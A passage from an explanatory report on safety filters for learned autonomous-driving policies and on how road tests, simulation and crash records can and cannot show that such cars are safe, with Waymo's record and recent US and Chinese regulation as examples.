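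The same approach may work less well in a car. Römer and colleagues left speed out of the policy's inputs so that slowing down wouldn't create an unfamiliar situation, but driving policies usually receive the car's speed, and some cloned policies have trouble starting again after a stop. Stopping a car on a motorway is also more dangerous than stopping a robot arm.

*AutoAgent0* makes a rough comparison in driving between a filter that could only change speed along the planned path and one that could also steer.

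| System | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Speed-only filter | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Filter that could also steer | 56.3% | 62.7 |

Steering helped the car complete more routes than braking alone, but the lower driving score suggests it also caused more infractions. The results come from one run on each of 160 routes. The filters could intervene only when their path scored higher than the policy's, which may have blocked some useful corrections.

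A reward-trained policy can practise continuing after corrections if the filter is active during training, like the shields described earlier. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this improved final performance, eliminated violations during training, and reduced chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the controls. In the earlier drifting-car experiment, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* reports that the filter made large corrections at first and fewer as the policy improved, but early on the car still strayed so far from its path that training drives ended prematurely.

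Despite a common concern, filtering doesn't have to limit what the policy can learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, a policy can reach the best performance that the safety constraints allow, even if the reward ignores safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots, stresses using the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. A stricter filter on the road than in training would put the policy in unfamiliar situations again.

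DAgger could in principle provide similar training for a policy learned by imitation if the filter were active while the policy drove, because the expert would then demonstrate how to continue after a correction.

### Adjusting strictness to the policy's confidence

Most safety filters are as strict on a familiar straight as in an unfamiliar bend. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (October 2026), Borquez and Fisac tested a filter that becomes stricter when the policy is less likely to be reliable. They estimated confidence in the policy with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. If it reconstructs a lidar scan poorly, the scan probably differs from those in training.

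The filter is a control barrier function based on the car's clearance from the track boundary during its best emergency stop. In one step, the car may use up to 55 per cent of that clearance at full confidence, but only up to 8 per cent at zero confidence.

The experiment used simulated model racing cars. The RL policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and the researchers tested it on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. They also reduced the tyre grip without adjusting the filter's model. They ran each method for 60 laps in each condition.

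| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | no completed laps |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and 2 to 4 per cent faster, a small gain from one policy in one simulator. Borquez and Fisac say the results are preliminary and need confirmation on real robots.

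The method also benefited because the car needed extra caution mainly in sharp corners, which happened to be unfamiliar. The autoencoder can't detect low grip, so on a familiar road with ice, confidence could stay high and the filter would remain permissive when the car most needed a safety margin.

Low confidence also worked badly as the only reason to intervene. *AutoAgent0* tested a monitor that slowed the car when the policy's own scores didn't clearly favour one path. With this monitor, 46.3 per cent of routes succeeded, the lowest rate among the filters the paper compared.

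### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous paths are rare. Suppose a policy proposes ten paths a second, one in 100,000 is dangerous, and the checker rejects 99 per cent of the dangerous paths and 0.1 per cent of the safe ones. Over 100,000 paths, or just under three hours of driving, it would reject about one dangerous path and 100 safe ones, so the car would react to a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

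Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, but this delays the response to real danger. At ten checks a second, waiting for a third warning adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels four metres. The confidence monitor in *AutoAgent0* required three consecutive warnings. In one scene there were fewer than three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

Changing the minimum score for accepting a path shows the same trade-off. *AutoAgent0* tried six values on 34 routes:

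| Minimum score | Collisions | Routes that timed out | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 65% |

The strictest setting prevented every collision, but more than a third of the routes timed out. The results in the middle rows are too close to identify a best threshold. Collisions rose from two to five when the threshold became slightly stricter, probably by chance.

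Unnecessary braking on a real road can injure people. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles and said in its recall notice that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". According to Claims Journal (2025), one of the problems involved cyclists in or near an adjacent crosswalk. NHTSA's summary doesn't identify which part of the software commanded the braking, but a safety filter that wrongly predicts a collision could create the same hazard.

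A gentler fallback can reduce this risk. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 20 metres behind the other. The rear driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so they need 63 metres to stop. If a false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, which leaves the rear driver only 45 metres. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops in 67 metres, and the rear driver has enough room. But gentle braking may not be enough if the danger is real, so the filter needs to estimate how urgent a danger is as well as detect it.

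## What tests and road data can show

To find out whether a constraint holds on the road, engineers have to count how often the car violates it. A false alarm every 100 seconds shows up in the first hour of testing, but fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car may drive for years without one.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3. If a fleet has driven $n$ miles with no fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is therefore about

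$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The US death rate was 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). A fleet must drive about 294 million miles (473 million km) without a death for $3/n$ to fall to that level, which takes more than five and a half years at a million miles a week.

Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 294 million miles without a death. A single death raises the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the required distance to about 465 million miles. The count also has to restart if new software changes how the car drives, unless the developer can justify pooling data across versions.

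Simulated test sets cover very little distance compared with how far people drive between crashes. Gigaflow's Waymax test had 44,097 scenes, which is about 3,700 km of driving if each scene lasts ten seconds and the average speed is 30 km/h. A policy with no collisions in that test could still crash once every 1,200 km, while American drivers average 829,000 km per reported crash.

Many test sets also favour difficult scenes. This reveals more failures per hour of testing, but estimating a failure rate per mile requires knowing how common each kind of scene is on the road. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of scenes where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van will have one such failure per million miles if those scenes occur once every 10,000 miles, and ten if they occur once every 1,000 miles.

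A developer can simulate far more driving than any test set contains. Waymo says it examines tens of billions of simulated miles. Ten billion miles without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at about a thirty-fourth of the current US rate, but only for the simulated world. More simulated miles reduce the error due to chance, but not errors in how the simulator represents pedestrians, tyres or sensors.

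### What distorts a simulated score

Replayed and reactive traffic bias collision rates in different ways. The size of each bias depends on the policy, so changing the traffic can change which of two policies looks safer. Testing with both types of traffic at least shows how much a result depends on which is used.

Counting only at-fault collisions reduces the bias from replayed traffic, but it can hide dangerous driving. A rear-end collision usually isn't counted against the car that was hit, even if that car braked unnecessarily, as the Zoox cars did. Test results should therefore include all collisions as well as the at-fault ones, with a separate count of unnecessary hard braking.

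Scores that mix safety with comfort and progress can rank a more dangerous policy higher. Suppose a collision sets a scene's score to zero. Policy A collides in 1 per cent of scenes and scores 97 in the others, for an average of 96. Policy B never collides and always scores 95. Policy A scores one point higher on average, although at that rate it would crash about every 17 minutes if each scene lasted ten seconds.

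A test score is even less informative when the policy was trained on the quantity the test measures. *DriveZero* lost points on nuPlan when its reward included red lights, because nuPlan doesn't count them. Picking the highest scorer among finished policies has a similar effect. If a team tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error of about 1 point, the best will look nearly 2 points better than it is. Testing on new scenes corrects this selection error, but checking how a policy handles red lights requires a measure that is in neither the reward nor the original score.

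Guan and colleagues argue that progress in network design is hard to interpret unless researchers use consistent benchmarks. Shared benchmarks let researchers compare policies, but every team can exploit the same gaps in them.

### Waymo's automated critic

People can't watch millions of miles of driving a week, so Waymo uses an AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving. Waymo says that without a separate critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". According to Waymo, the critic analyses driving on the road and in simulation, looking for unsafe behaviour, broken traffic laws, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases.

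Like an onboard checker, the critic is less useful if it misses the same problems as the driving system. Using the critic's scores as a training reward would bring back the problem of training on the test, although Waymo doesn't say it does this.

To measure what the critic misses, people have to check a random sample of the driving it approved. By the rule of three, they would have to check 300,000 miles and find no serious violations to show that approved driving contains less than one per 100,000 miles. Waymo's description does not include an error rate for the critic.

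### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
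| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on surface streets only. Waymo makes three further adjustments:

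- It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
- It counts the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes. A typical human crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
- It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

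The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, by a rough calculation from the published rates. The airbag comparison uses no such adjustment and also shows a reduction of 82 per cent. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had about 180, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain.

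Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's rate of these collisions was only 48 per cent lower than human drivers', compared with 96 per cent lower for collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these totals can't show how often its cars' braking contributed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

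This supports Waymo's main result, but the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and the rate was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

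Both studies compare Waymo with the whole population of drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the service prevents, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

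Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, saying that it would need more miles to do so. Its record also combines many software versions, so an improvement or a new fault in the latest version could take a long time to show up in the data.

### Why the record can't compare imitation with RL

Waymo's crash rate depends on its learned driving models, but also on lidar, radar, detailed maps, the validation layer and remote staff who can give the cars guidance on request. Waymo has published research on both imitation learning and RL, and uses some RL in its system, but the crash data don't separate the effects of the two methods.

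A fair test would change only the training method, and it would need a lot of driving. If one version had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had 20 per cent fewer, each would have to drive about 530 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is nearly twice the distance in Waymo's entire record.

Developers can compare methods sooner by counting near misses, but the counts can mislead. A policy that brakes earlier might have fewer near misses in front but be hit from behind more often.

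### Breaking a rule without a crash

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter (2026) describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and quotes Waymo as saying that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

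California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson says in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

These work-zone entries don't appear in Waymo's injury statistics because nobody was hurt, and the human benchmarks exclude freeways anyway. But a car among road workers is dangerous even if it hits no one, so violations of the constraint "stay out of closed work zones" need to be counted separately.

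Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes an earlier recall of about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and resumed the rides later in the year, before the November incidents. Waymo called the latest cases "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw them as a recurrence that earlier corrections had failed to prevent.

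The $3/n$ calculation assumes independent events, but in this case three cars entered the same closure. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, so a fleet can drive millions of miles without a failure and then have several in one day when an unusual situation arises.

The reported reasons for the order describe what the cars did but not how Waymo trained them. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, plan a path around it or check that path, or several of these failures may have combined. The incidents are therefore not evidence for or against imitation or RL. Potter reports that before freeways reopen to the cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

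### What regulators ask for

Under rules California approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test a light autonomous vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). This testing can expose a bad system but is too short to establish that a system is safe. By the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate of such crashes is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark.

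The rules therefore also require a "structured safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, the developer describes the system and its hazards, makes claims about each, and gives the evidence. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release its software, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

The evidence available for a safety case depends on the type of constraint. For a penalty or an expected-cost limit, the developer can present only measured violation rates. For a shield, the developer can present the proof and test its assumptions. If the proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the fleet can record how hard vehicles ahead brake. If none of 30,000 independent emergency stops exceeds 8 m/s², the true share that do is below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Emergency stops are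 much more common than deaths, so this evidence accumulates faster than evidence about death rates.

China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no supervision under set conditions. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), the main requirements are that the system be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, pose no unreasonable risk to others, and perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it has to stop driving.

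The standard has three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (殷 and 龚, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes test mileage as supporting evidence under the new system, whereas before it was the main measure of progress. The benchmark of an attentive driver is also stricter than the one in Waymo's analysis, and the missing mileage data make it harder to express as a crash rate.

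According to TechNode, the final text covers the driving task, interaction with the user, user notices, safety assurance and remote assistance. This list, SESEC's summary and the reported California rules include no required training method. Based on these accounts, a manufacturer may use imitation learning, RL or both if it can show that the finished system is safe.

China may adopt more specific rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists a proposed mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules, which could catch violations that crash statistics miss. It also lists draft guidance, open for comment until 10 December 2026, on developing and testing end-to-end driving models. The guidance would not be mandatory, but it could influence how companies train their models.
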